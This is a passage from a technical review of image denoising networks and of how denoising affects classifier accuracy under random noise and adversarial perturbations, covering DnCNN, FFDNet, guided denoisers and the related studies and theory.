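Nobody can write down p(y) for photographs, but a denoiser can be trained without it. Comparing the formula with x̂ = y − R(y) shows that an ideal DnCNN would output R(y) = −σ² ∇log p(y). Training on pairs of noisy and clean images therefore teaches the network to approximate this gradient. Diffusion models rely on this fact.

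A denoiser that fit its training data perfectly would generalise poorly. Its output would be the conditional mean computed as if the training images were the only clean images, which is a weighted average of those images. At low noise, this average would be close to the training image nearest the input. *Physics Matters in PnP* describes this as a memorisation effect. A practical denoiser has to fall short of that optimum and learn patterns that carry over to new photographs.

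### Why fine texture disappears

The formula gives an exact answer for a single pixel. Let x be the difference between its clean value and the local average, and suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². A small s describes faint texture and a large s describes strong edges. The noise adds its own variance, so y is normal with variance s² + σ², and:

log p(y) = −y² / (2(s² + σ²)) + constant

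The slope of this is −y/(s² + σ²). Putting it into Tweedie's formula gives:

E[x|y] = y · s² / (s² + σ²)

The best estimate shrinks every deviation from the local average by the same factor. This shrinks detail along with the noise, because each deviation is a single number and the two can't be separated within it. The table gives the average share of the detail's amplitude that remains.

| Strength of the detail | Kept at σ = 5 | Kept at σ = 25 | Kept at σ = 50 |
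|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5 (faint texture) | 50% | 4% | 1% |
| s = 10 | 80% | 14% | 4% |
| s = 25 | 96% | 50% | 20% |
| s = 50 (strong edge) | 99% | 80% | 50% |

At σ = 25, denoising removes almost all faint texture but keeps most of the contrast of a strong edge. Losing the texture barely increases the squared error. For texture with standard deviation s = 5, the mean squared error is 24.0 for the best possible estimate, 25 if the texture is removed completely, and 625 if the noise is left in place.

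A real denoiser can do better than this because it uses many pixels at once. Suppose a regular stripe pattern with s = 5 fills DnCNN's window of 35 × 35 pixels, and only the pattern's strength is unknown. Matching the window against the pattern combines 1,225 pixels, which raises the pattern's strength relative to the noise by a factor of √1225 = 35. The effective s is then 175, so the pattern keeps 98% of its amplitude. A denoiser can't do this with irregular texture, such as gravel or fur, because it doesn't know the pattern in advance.

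DnCNN's test results show the same dependence on repetition, and they also show that its window limits how much repetition it can use. It scored higher than every method it was compared with on 10 of the 12 standard test images, and the two exceptions had the most repetitive structure. On one of these, "Barbara", DnCNN scored 30.00 dB at σ = 25, while WNNM, which gathers similar patches from a much larger area, scored 31.24 dB.

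The single-pixel formula also uses the same s everywhere, but most areas of a photograph have little detail and a few have strong edges. A trained network can use the surrounding pixels to distinguish these areas, so it can smooth a clear sky heavily and leave the roofline nearly intact.

### One noise level, a range of levels or a map

The amount of shrinkage depends on σ, so a denoiser needs information about σ. The most direct solution is to train a separate network for each noise level, and the alternative is to train a single blind denoiser for a range of levels. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of DnCNN. The blind version has 20 layers and covers σ from 0 to 55. On BSD68 it scored 0.12 dB lower than the specialised networks at σ = 15, 0.07 dB lower at σ = 25 and the same at σ = 50.

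This drop in quality is small only within the training range. On the colour version of BSD68, colour DnCNN and FFDNet scored 27.92 and 27.96 dB at σ = 50. At σ = 75, FFDNet scored 26.24 dB, but DnCNN scored only 24.47 dB, below even the colour version of BM3D. In a test of how well denoisers generalise in *IDF* (2025), DnCNN scored 15.87 dB at σ = 50, less than 2 dB above the unfiltered image. A pipeline that faces deliberate noise can't assume the attacker will stay within the training range.

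FFDNet's noise map, which gives σ at every position, lets one network handle every noise level from 0 to 75. On BSD68, a network given σ scores about 0.1 dB higher than a blind network of the same kind. The map helps much more when the noise varies across the image. In one example, the noisy image scored 20.55 dB. FFDNet raised this to 27.45 dB with a uniform map set to the average noise level, and to 30.08 dB with the correct map.

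CBDNet, introduced by Guo, Yan and colleagues in *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs* (2018), has its own noise detector, a five-layer network that estimates a noise map. A 16-layer U-Net then takes the map and the image as input. CBDNet performed about as well as a single blind network under weak noise and better under heavy noise. It targets camera noise, which spreads between neighbouring pixels during in-camera processing. Adding that processing to the simulated training noise improved the score on real photographs by more than 5 dB over training with plain Gaussian noise. Evidently, a denoiser that removes one kind of noise well won't necessarily do so for another.

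### Setting σ too low or too high

The shrinkage formula shows the effect of assuming the wrong σ. If the true noise level is 25 but the denoiser assumes 12.5, it keeps 14% of the variation in an area of faint texture instead of 4%. Most of that variation is noise, so the remaining noise rises from about 1 to about 3.5 and becomes visible as grain. If the denoiser assumes 50, a strong edge keeps 50% of its contrast instead of 80%.

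Real denoisers behave in much the same way. BM3D and FFDNet leave visible noise when σ is set too low, and FFDNet can erase faint lines when it is set too high. Very large overestimates can also produce artefacts. Some trained versions of FFDNet produced them when the map was set to 60 for an image with σ = 25, and suppressing them required choosing the network's starting weights carefully.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed FFDNet's input noise level and varied the true noise. The score fell when the true noise was stronger than the setting and stayed about the same when it was weaker. A denoiser set for σ = 50 would therefore return an image at roughly 26 dB even if its input were almost clean.

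When a person will view the image, slightly overestimating the noise is safer than underestimating it, because leftover grain is more noticeable than missing faint detail. Guo and colleagues therefore trained CBDNet's noise estimator with a loss that multiplies the squared error by α when the estimate is too high and by 1 − α when it is too low, with α below 0.5. With α = 0.3, an underestimate is penalized more than twice as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. This may be one reason CBDNet made weakly noisy images worse in the comparison by Ghanbaralizadeh Bahnemiri and colleagues, although its training on camera noise probably contributed too.

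## What denoising gains and costs the classifier

PSNR measures how closely a denoised image matches the original, but a defender cares whether the classifier labels it correctly. The studies below report classification accuracy under random noise, with σ on the 0–255 scale unless stated otherwise.

### Accuracy on noisy photographs

Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the noisy photographs with two convolutional networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), before and after denoising them. The table shows the share of correct labels with one of their own denoisers.

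| σ | AlexNet, noisy | AlexNet, denoised | VGG-16, noisy | VGG-16, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.2% | – | 69.6% | – |
| 15 | 57.8% | 58.5% | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| 25 | 50.8% | 58.1% | 61.3% | 68.2% |
| 50 | 30.8% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 60.3% |
| 90 | 9.4% | 46.4% | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| 130 | 2.2% | 36.3% | 9.1% | 34.0% |

Weak noise reduces accuracy only slightly, so a denoiser has little to restore. At σ = 25, denoising recovers more than 80% of the lost accuracy for both classifiers. At σ = 50, it recovers 80% for AlexNet but only about 54% for VGG-16. VGG-16 is ten points more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs, but this lead disappears by σ = 90. Its advantage may depend on fine detail that heavy denoising removes.

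These figures are close to a best case, because each row uses a denoiser trained for exactly that row's noise level. Wu and colleagues also trained a blind version on varying noise levels. On a separate set of 24 photographs at σ = 90, it scored 19.4 dB, compared with 26.5 dB for the matched version. They don't report how well the classifiers did on the blind version's output.

At each of three noise levels, AlexNet labelled between 2.5% and 3.5% of the images correctly when they were noisy but got both the clean and the denoised versions wrong. For VGG-16 the share was between 1.4% and 1.8%. This can happen when an image lies close to the boundary between two labels, because random noise can move it to the right side as well as the wrong one.

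Later classifiers may tolerate more noise. In *Deep Class Aware Denoising*, Remez, Litany and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to pictures of pets and checked whether Inception-v3, a newer and deeper network, changed its top label. It kept the same label for more than 85% of the pictures even under heavy noise. But they used only a few tens of pictures, and the unchanged labels may not all have been correct.

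### Training the classifier on noisy images

A classifier trained only on clean photographs has not learned to ignore noise. The main alternative to denoising is to train it on noisy images, either from scratch or by further training an existing network. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that both methods can raise accuracy on distorted images, with training from scratch usually as good or better. It also warns that a very deep network can overfit on a small set of distorted images. Unlike denoising, training on noisy images requires access to the classifier and labelled training data.

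Wen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Noises Bother Human and Neural Networks In the Same Way?*, compared the two approaches on brain scans, using a classifier that sorts tumours into three classes. They trained on 2,500 images and tested on 300, with the same σ in both sets. They trained one denoiser to minimise pixel error and the other to minimise the classifier's error.

| σ | Trained on clean images, no denoiser | Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | Denoiser trained on pixel error | Denoiser trained on classification error |
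|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| 70 | 35.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 90 | 34.3% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

The classifier trained on clean images did barely better than guessing among three classes. Training it on noisy images raised its accuracy by about 55 points without any denoiser. The pixel-error denoiser scored another 1 to 3.6 points higher, or three to eleven of the 300 test images. Denoising therefore did best here, but comparing it only with the clean-trained classifier would greatly exaggerate its advantage over retraining.

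The scans come from 233 patients, with about 13 images each, and Wen and colleagues describe splitting them by image. If scans of one patient ended up in both the training and test sets, all the accuracies except the near-random ones could be too high.

Filtering can also make a retrained classifier worse. Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, trained a separate network for each noise level, once on noisy images and once on filtered ones. They tested each network on images prepared in the same way as its training set. Their filter was non-local means, an older method that averages similar patches, and not a convolutional denoiser. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes:

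| σ | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 20 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 30 | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| 40 | 69.9% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 62.8% |

The network trained and tested on clean images reached 81.9% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers at σ = 50, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 79.9%. Nazaré and colleagues think the filter blurred away information that the classifier needed. They add that other filter settings might have worked better, and a trained denoiser would probably have kept more detail. Their results for impulse noise support this, because a median filter, which suits that noise, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every noise level.

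The same group had reported better results from filtering a year earlier. In *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016) used linear classifiers on hand-designed image features. Filtering generally improved accuracy on noisy images, but never to the level reached on clean ones. A convolutional network can learn its own features from noisy images, so it may benefit less from filtering.

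### How filtering can help without adding information

A denoiser works only from the noisy image, so its output can't contain more information about the correct label than the noisy image did. In information theory, this is an instance of the data processing inequality. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved a version for classification with two classes:

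lowest possible error on noisy images ≤ lowest possible error on denoised images

They conclude that if the noise is known, the defender should simulate it, train the classifier on the result and leave out the denoiser.

The inequality applies to an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable label. Real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, and Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show how much this matters in a simplified problem. Each "image" is a list of d numbers from one of two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The classifier averages N training examples from each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. When d is large, its error rate is approximately:

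error ≈ Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

Q(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds t. S is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by (2σ)², so a larger S means the classes are easier to tell apart.

In this formula, d appears only in terms divided by N or N². These terms vanish with unlimited training data, leaving the ideal error Q(√S). With little data, reducing d lowers the error if it preserves the difference between the classes.

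When S = 2.25 and d = 2,000, a classifier trained on 100 examples per class has an error of about 26%, and discarding 1,000 dimensions that contain only noise reduces it to about 20%. With 10,000 examples per class, the same step reduces the error only from 7.1% to 6.9%. The ideal classifier's error is 6.7%.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with a real denoiser, DnCNN. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, on noisy CIFAR-10 images and on the same images after denoising. Training and test images had the same noise level, either σ = 0.25 or σ = 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Denoising lowered the classifier's error, and the relative improvement first grew and then shrank as they added labelled images.

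Their DnCNN was trained on 15,000 additional clean images without labels, so it added information about photographs that the classifier lacked. However, a denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. This theory may also explain why denoising helped Wen and colleagues, who had only 2,500 training images, while filtering hurt Nazaré and colleagues, who had 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The filters also differed in quality, so the comparison is inconclusive.

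### Why a higher PSNR need not mean higher accuracy

At σ = 50, the filter that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.1% to 62.8% also raised the PSNR from 15.0 to 19.5 dB. The denoiser with the higher PSNR can also be the worse one for classification. At σ = 90, Wu and colleagues' network reached 25.35 dB, compared with 24.94 dB for CBM3D, the colour version of BM3D. But VGG-16 labelled 52.0% of the images correctly after CBM3D and 45.8% after the network. With 1,000 images, a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. AlexNet did slightly better with the network, so the best denoiser for one classifier may not be the best for another.

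PSNR gives equal weight to every squared pixel error, while a classifier depends on particular patterns. As an invented example, suppose that two dog breeds differ mainly in the texture of their fur. One denoiser keeps the texture but leaves some grain, with a mean squared error of 60. Another removes both and has an error of 40, of which 25 comes from the missing texture. The second denoiser's PSNR is 1.8 dB higher, but it has removed the texture the classifier needs to tell the breeds apart.

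Losing texture matters because convolutional classifiers rely on it heavily. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) cut photographs into square patches and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but preserves local texture. A standard network recognised more of the shuffled photographs than one they had modified to rely less on texture. Denoising at high σ has roughly the opposite effect, keeping strong outlines and removing faint texture. The smooth result also differs from the sharp photographs the classifier was trained on.

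Liu and colleagues describe the conflict mathematically. They define C(D, P) as the lowest error rate that a fixed classifier can achieve on restored images under two limits:

- The average distortion, such as the mean squared error, is at most D.
- The statistical difference between restored images and clean ones is at most P.

They prove that C never increases when either limit is relaxed. Requiring low distortion can therefore raise the classifier's error but can't lower it. The theorem allows C to stay constant, so it doesn't show how large the conflict is for real photographs.

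If the noise is unknown, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the classifier fixed and training the restoration method to reduce classification error. The last column of Wen and colleagues' table gives some support for training a denoiser this way. Their classification-trained denoiser beat the pixel-trained one at all three noise levels, but only by two to four images out of 300. They made a similar comparison for segmentation, in which a network outlines organs. They measured this with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. On heart scans with σ = 70, the score rose from 0.779 to 0.798. In their example, the better denoiser's output looked noisier.

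### Noise that was not in the training data

Most of these results come from tests with the same kind and strength of noise as in training. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, tests classifiers on corruptions they are not supposed to have trained on. It applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. If a classifier has trained on Gaussian noise, its score on that part of the benchmark no longer measures how well it classifies images with unfamiliar corruptions, and the other corruptions are a better test.

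Nazaré and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind. They tested every network on 21 versions of each dataset: the clean images, ten versions with Gaussian or impulse noise, and a filtered copy of each noisy version. The table shows average accuracy over all 21.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 40 | 51.8% | 75.6% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 40, then filtered | 41.8% | 61.0% |

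Training on Gaussian noise made the networks more resilient overall, while training on filtered images made them less resilient. However, the comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage because half the test versions were noisy and unfiltered. A pipeline that filters every input would never pass such images to its classifier.

A denoiser may handle a modest change in noise level better than a classifier retrained on noisy images does. Wen and colleagues trained both on brain scans with σ = 70. On cleaner scans with σ = 50, the retrained classifier fell to 86.0%, while the pipeline with the pixel-trained denoiser scored 95.3%. At σ = 90, the classifier scored 90.6% and the pipeline scored 92.0%.

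With much stronger noise (σ = 150), the results were mixed. The noise-trained network outlined heart structures with a Dice score of 0.605, compared with 0.455 for the pipeline with the denoiser. For brain tumours, the pipeline scored higher, with 0.580 compared with 0.504.

Training only on noisy images can also sharply reduce accuracy on clean ones. In *Enhancing Malware Detection Resilience*, Dong and Kotenko (2025) turned the bytes of malicious programs into pixels and trained classifiers to recognise the 25 malware families in the MALIMG dataset. DenseNet, a convolutional classifier, reached 98.48% accuracy when trained and tested on clean images. According to their description, they then added Gaussian noise to the training images and tested on the original clean ones, and accuracy fell to 23.73%. When they denoised the training images first, it recovered to 79.31%.

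The study's abstract gives the improvement in accuracy as 23.73% to 88.84%, but this combines results for two kinds of noise. The 88.84% is for speckle noise, which is proportional to each pixel's brightness and had lowered accuracy only to 84.51% before denoising.

These figures therefore show that a denoiser can repair noisy training data, but they don't measure how well it protects a classifier from noisy inputs. The denoiser also cleaned the same images it had trained on. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy images might have avoided much of the original loss, but Dong and Kotenko did not test this. They intended the noise to imitate how malware authors disguise their code, though randomly changing every byte would usually stop a program from working.

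### Deciding whether to filter every image

A defender who keeps the classifier as it is has three options: never denoise, always denoise, or denoise only the images that a noise detector flags. The best choice depends on how many inputs are noisy. Suppose the classifier has these accuracies, which are invented for illustration:

| Input | Not denoised | Denoised |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76% | 75% |
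| Noisy images | 40% | 70% |

Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of noisy images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. With detection, accuracy on clean images is 0.95 × 76 + 0.05 × 75 = 75.95%. On noisy images it is 0.90 × 70 + 0.10 × 40 = 67%. If p is the share of inputs that are noisy, the overall accuracy in per cent is:

- never denoise: 76 − 36p
- always denoise: 75 − 5p
- detect first: 75.95 − 8.95p

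| Share of noisy inputs | Never denoise | Always denoise | Detect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.3% | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 24% | 67.4% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 58.0% | 72.5% | 71.5% |

Detecting noise first gives higher accuracy than always denoising only when fewer than about 24% of inputs are noisy. The threshold is this low because filtering a clean image lowers accuracy by one point on average, while missing a noisy image lowers it by 30. Compared with always denoising, detecting first raises accuracy by at most 0.95 points, when every input is clean, and lowers it by as much as 3 points, when every input is noisy. A defender who can't estimate the share of noisy inputs therefore risks less by always denoising.

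The threshold is sensitive to how much filtering clean images lowers accuracy. Wu, Wen and Nazaré and their colleagues applied their denoisers only to noisy images, so their results don't directly measure this loss. Image quality allows a rough guess at the loss when the denoiser is set too high. FFDNet set for σ = 50 would return even a nearly clean image at roughly 26 dB. Wu and colleagues' denoised images at σ = 50 had a similar quality, 27.8 dB, and the two classifiers were 5.6 and 9.3 points less accurate on them than on clean images. If filtering clean images lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 1, detecting first is better until about 61% of inputs are noisy.

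The detector's miss rate matters just as much. With the original one-point loss, detecting 99% of noisy images raises the threshold from 24% to 76%. The threshold is also 76% if the detector misses 10% of noisy images but each miss lowers accuracy by only 3 points. Such a small loss may be realistic for random noise, because weak noise is the hardest to detect and does the least damage. At σ = 15, denoising improved accuracy by only 0.7 points for AlexNet and 3.5 for VGG-16.

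## Why a Gaussian denoiser leaves adversarial perturbations behind

Denoising restores much of the accuracy that a classifier loses to random noise, but it often fails to remove adversarial perturbations, even though they are far smaller than that noise. This happens because the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size.

### Random noise and aligned perturbations

The effect of direction is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes a single score from the d values of an image x and chooses between two labels according to the score's sign:

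score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each term of w · δ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms largely cancel. Their variances add, so the change in the score has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights.

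The noise itself has an L2 length of about σ√d. An attacker with the same allowance can point all of it along w:

δ = σ√d · w / ‖w‖, so w · δ = σ√d ‖w‖

The aligned perturbation moves the score √d times as far as a typical draw of the noise, and √d is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

This is why tiny perturbations can do more harm than heavy noise. With pixels from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves the score by 0.25‖w‖. A perturbation aligned with w and with an L2 length of 0.5 moves it by 0.5‖w‖, twice as far, although it is almost 200 times shorter than the noise.

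*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d gap for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface separating two labels, is nearly flat around the image. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers other types of noise, including Gaussian noise correlated between pixels.

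Real networks are also much more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random ones. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a successful adversarial perturbation for 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs they tested on ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those photographs, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. For 97.5% of those photographs, none of the random perturbations caused an error. In the same test on small CIFAR-10 images, where √d is only 55, random perturbations caused errors on about 41% of the vulnerable images in a typical two-class problem.

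### What a filter removes and what it leaves

A Gaussian denoiser separates noise from the image based on how photographs usually look. Its training does not depend on w, so training does not make it remove noise more thoroughly in the directions that matter to the classifier.

The shrinkage formula s² / (s² + σ²) roughly estimates the fraction of a perturbation that survives. It applies to any deviation from the local average, whether it comes from the picture, noise or an attacker. Suppose an attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255 leads the noise detector to estimate σ = 4 on the 0–255 scale. The denoiser then keeps 61% of the perturbation in areas of faint texture (s = 5), 86% where s = 10 and 98% where s = 25. A higher σ would remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture's detail.

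Even strong filtering may not be enough. If a denoiser reduces every perturbation to a tenth of its size, random noise that moved the score by 1 unit will move it by 0.1. An aligned perturbation of the same length that moved the score by 388 units will still move it by 38.8, far more than the random noise did before filtering.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied attackers who can perturb an image only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. When m is 1% of d, the formula gives a factor of ten, and the average for two ImageNet classifiers was within 4% of that.

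An idealised denoiser that deleted 99% of all directions would therefore force the attacker to use a perturbation ten times as long. A perturbation that originally needed an L2 length of 0.2 would then need a length of only 2. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that changes each colour value by about 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. The same denoiser would raise the PSNR of a noisy image by 20 dB, compared with about 9 dB for the best real denoiser at σ = 25. A real denoiser also keeps the directions in which photographs vary, rather than random ones. The classifier probably relies on those directions too, so the attacker may need a shorter perturbation than the formula suggests.

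### What errors in noise imply

Random noise and adversarial perturbations are still related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both expose the same set of errors. For a linear classifier the relation is exact. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are on the wrong side of the boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is:

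distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, the distance from the clean image to an error is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the error is more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

Ford and colleagues checked this relation on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. At σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack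 that allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

A second result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the classifier. Among noisy copies of an image, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The inequality therefore also covers a pipeline with a denoiser inside it. At σ = 0.25, the limits are:

| Pipeline's error rate on noisy copies | Median distance to the nearest error, at most |
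|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0.93 |

A denoiser that cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling on the typical noisy copy's distance from an error from 0.32 to 0.58. For that distance to exceed 0.5, the pipeline must misclassify fewer than 2.3% of the copies. This kind of robustness therefore requires good accuracy under noise.

High accuracy on noisy images isn't sufficient for adversarial robustness, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and it concerns images that are already noisy. An attacker usually starts from a clean image, where a blind denoiser detects little noise and subtracts little, so the pipeline behaves much like the bare classifier. It can be highly accurate at σ = 0.25 and still make errors very close to the clean image. The defender can deliberately add noise to every input so that attacked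 images are noisy too.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing proposed defences on noise as a quick check, since the failed defences they examined had not improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. Passing this test is little evidence that a Gaussian denoiser works against adversarial perturbations, because the denoiser was trained to remove Gaussian noise and should pass anyway.

Studies that trained classifiers on noisy images disagree on how much this improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats used a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost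 everywhere. Restricting the attacks to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

### A U-Net trained on the attacks themselves

The Gaussian-trained autoencoder of Gu and Rigazio shows that a denoiser can work against oblivious attacks, at least on handwritten digits. Even a simple blur cut their convolutional classifier's error on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8%, though it raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. They concluded that the perturbations consist mostly of fine detail. A digit is a few broad strokes on a plain background, so a filter can remove fine detail with little harm, whereas it would damage a photograph more.

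In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) ran the main test on photographs, with Inception-v3 as the target classifier. They attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs in seven ways, using the fast gradient sign method and repeated versions of it against three networks, singly or together. This gave 210,000 adversarial images with L∞ limits from 1 to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

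They trained two denoisers to turn these images back into the originals, using the sum of absolute pixel errors as the loss. One was a convolutional autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, and the other was a U-Net that predicts the perturbation and subtracts it, as DnCNN does with noise. The table shows the results on adversarial versions of 10,000 other photographs. Pixel error is the average distance from the clean image, on the study's own scale.

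| | No defence | Autoencoder | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, attack size 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Pixel error, attack size 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy, attack size 4 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy, attack size 16 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error at size 16, but accuracy fell slightly. At size 4, it removed about a fifth of the error and accuracy rose by 5.5 points. The autoencoder left images much further from the originals, yet the classifier did far better on them. Its narrow middle layer probably discarded most of the perturbation along with the fine detail, which would also explain why accuracy fell by 18 points on clean images.

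The U-Net helped more against attacks computed on a different network, Inception-v4. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.5% at size 4 and from 41.0% to 55.7% at size 16. These perturbations are less precisely aligned with the target classifier's weights, so their effect is closer to that of random noise.

None of these denoisers was trained on Gaussian noise, so the study is only indirect evidence about a Gaussian denoiser. But the U-Net's training data included the same types of attack as the test, an advantage that a Gaussian denoiser lacks.

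### How the residue grows inside the classifier

To find out why lower pixel error did not bring higher accuracy, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining perturbation through the classifier. Let f_l(x) be the features that layer l computes from a clean image x, and let x′ be an altered version of the image. The relative change at that layer is:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The bars denote the sum of absolute values. The researchers averaged E_l over 30 photographs for four kinds of altered image: adversarial images of size 16, the same images after the U-Net, images with Gaussian noise, and images from a second denoiser described below.

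The adversarial perturbation was small at the pixels but grew large by the top layer. The U-Net left a much smaller perturbation at the pixels, but this also grew from layer to layer until it was close to the undefended level. Gaussian noise did not grow this way and was far lower at the top layer. Liao and colleagues call the growth of the remaining perturbation the error amplification effect.

This may happen because each layer, like the linear classifier, computes weighted sums of its inputs. Random changes partly cancel in each layer's sums, while the attacker chooses changes that add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned perturbation grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer. A denoiser that reduces it to 38% of its original size then undoes less than two and a half layers of growth, and Inception-v3 has dozens of layers.

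That experiment used only thirty photographs, one attack and one classifier, but others support the same conclusion. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) trained a U-Net and a related network to minimize squared error, using small ImageNet photographs and attacks computed on ResNet-18. Placed in front of one classifier, the related network reduced the mean squared error of the strongest attack from 6.0 to 2.7. It raised accuracy from 27.1% to 45.5%, about a third of the way back to the 82.0% that the classifier reached on clean images.

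Yoon and colleagues also measured the change in features, for five classifiers and 1,000 images. They found a sudden jump in the last layer instead of steady growth. This difference may come partly from the measure. They did not divide the change by the size of the clean features, so a layer with larger values shows a larger change.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each step through the network amplifies an attack with what harmless changes do at the same step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, at least one step amplified the change abnormally for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images altered by cropping, flipping or random noise. The second figure is low partly because those harmless changes set the threshold for "abnormal". On average, a single step accounted for 70% of the total amplification under attack. The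 step varied with the classifier and dataset, and in some networks it was the first. Amplification is therefore common, but often more abrupt than it appears in the curves of Liao and colleagues.

### Training the denoiser on the classifier's output

Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and changed its loss. Their guided denoiser minimises the difference between the classifier's outputs for the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x:

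loss = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the list of class scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The classifier's weights stay fixed during training, and the gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser. The clean image supplies the target, so this training needs no labels.

For the linear classifier, the loss is |w · (x̂ − x)|, so a pixel error of a given size produces the largest loss when it lies along w and no loss when it is at right angles to w. Training on this loss therefore strongly pushes the denoiser to remove the part of the perturbation along w, which the pixel loss weights the same as any other part.

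Instead of the class scores, one variant uses the features of the last convolutional layer and another uses the error on the true label. The table also includes ensemble adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on adversarial images computed from several networks and uses no denoiser.

| Defence | Clean | Inception-v3 attacks, size 4 | Inception-v3 attacks, size 16 | Inception-v4 attacks, size 4 | Inception-v4 attacks, size 16 |
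|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, class-score loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
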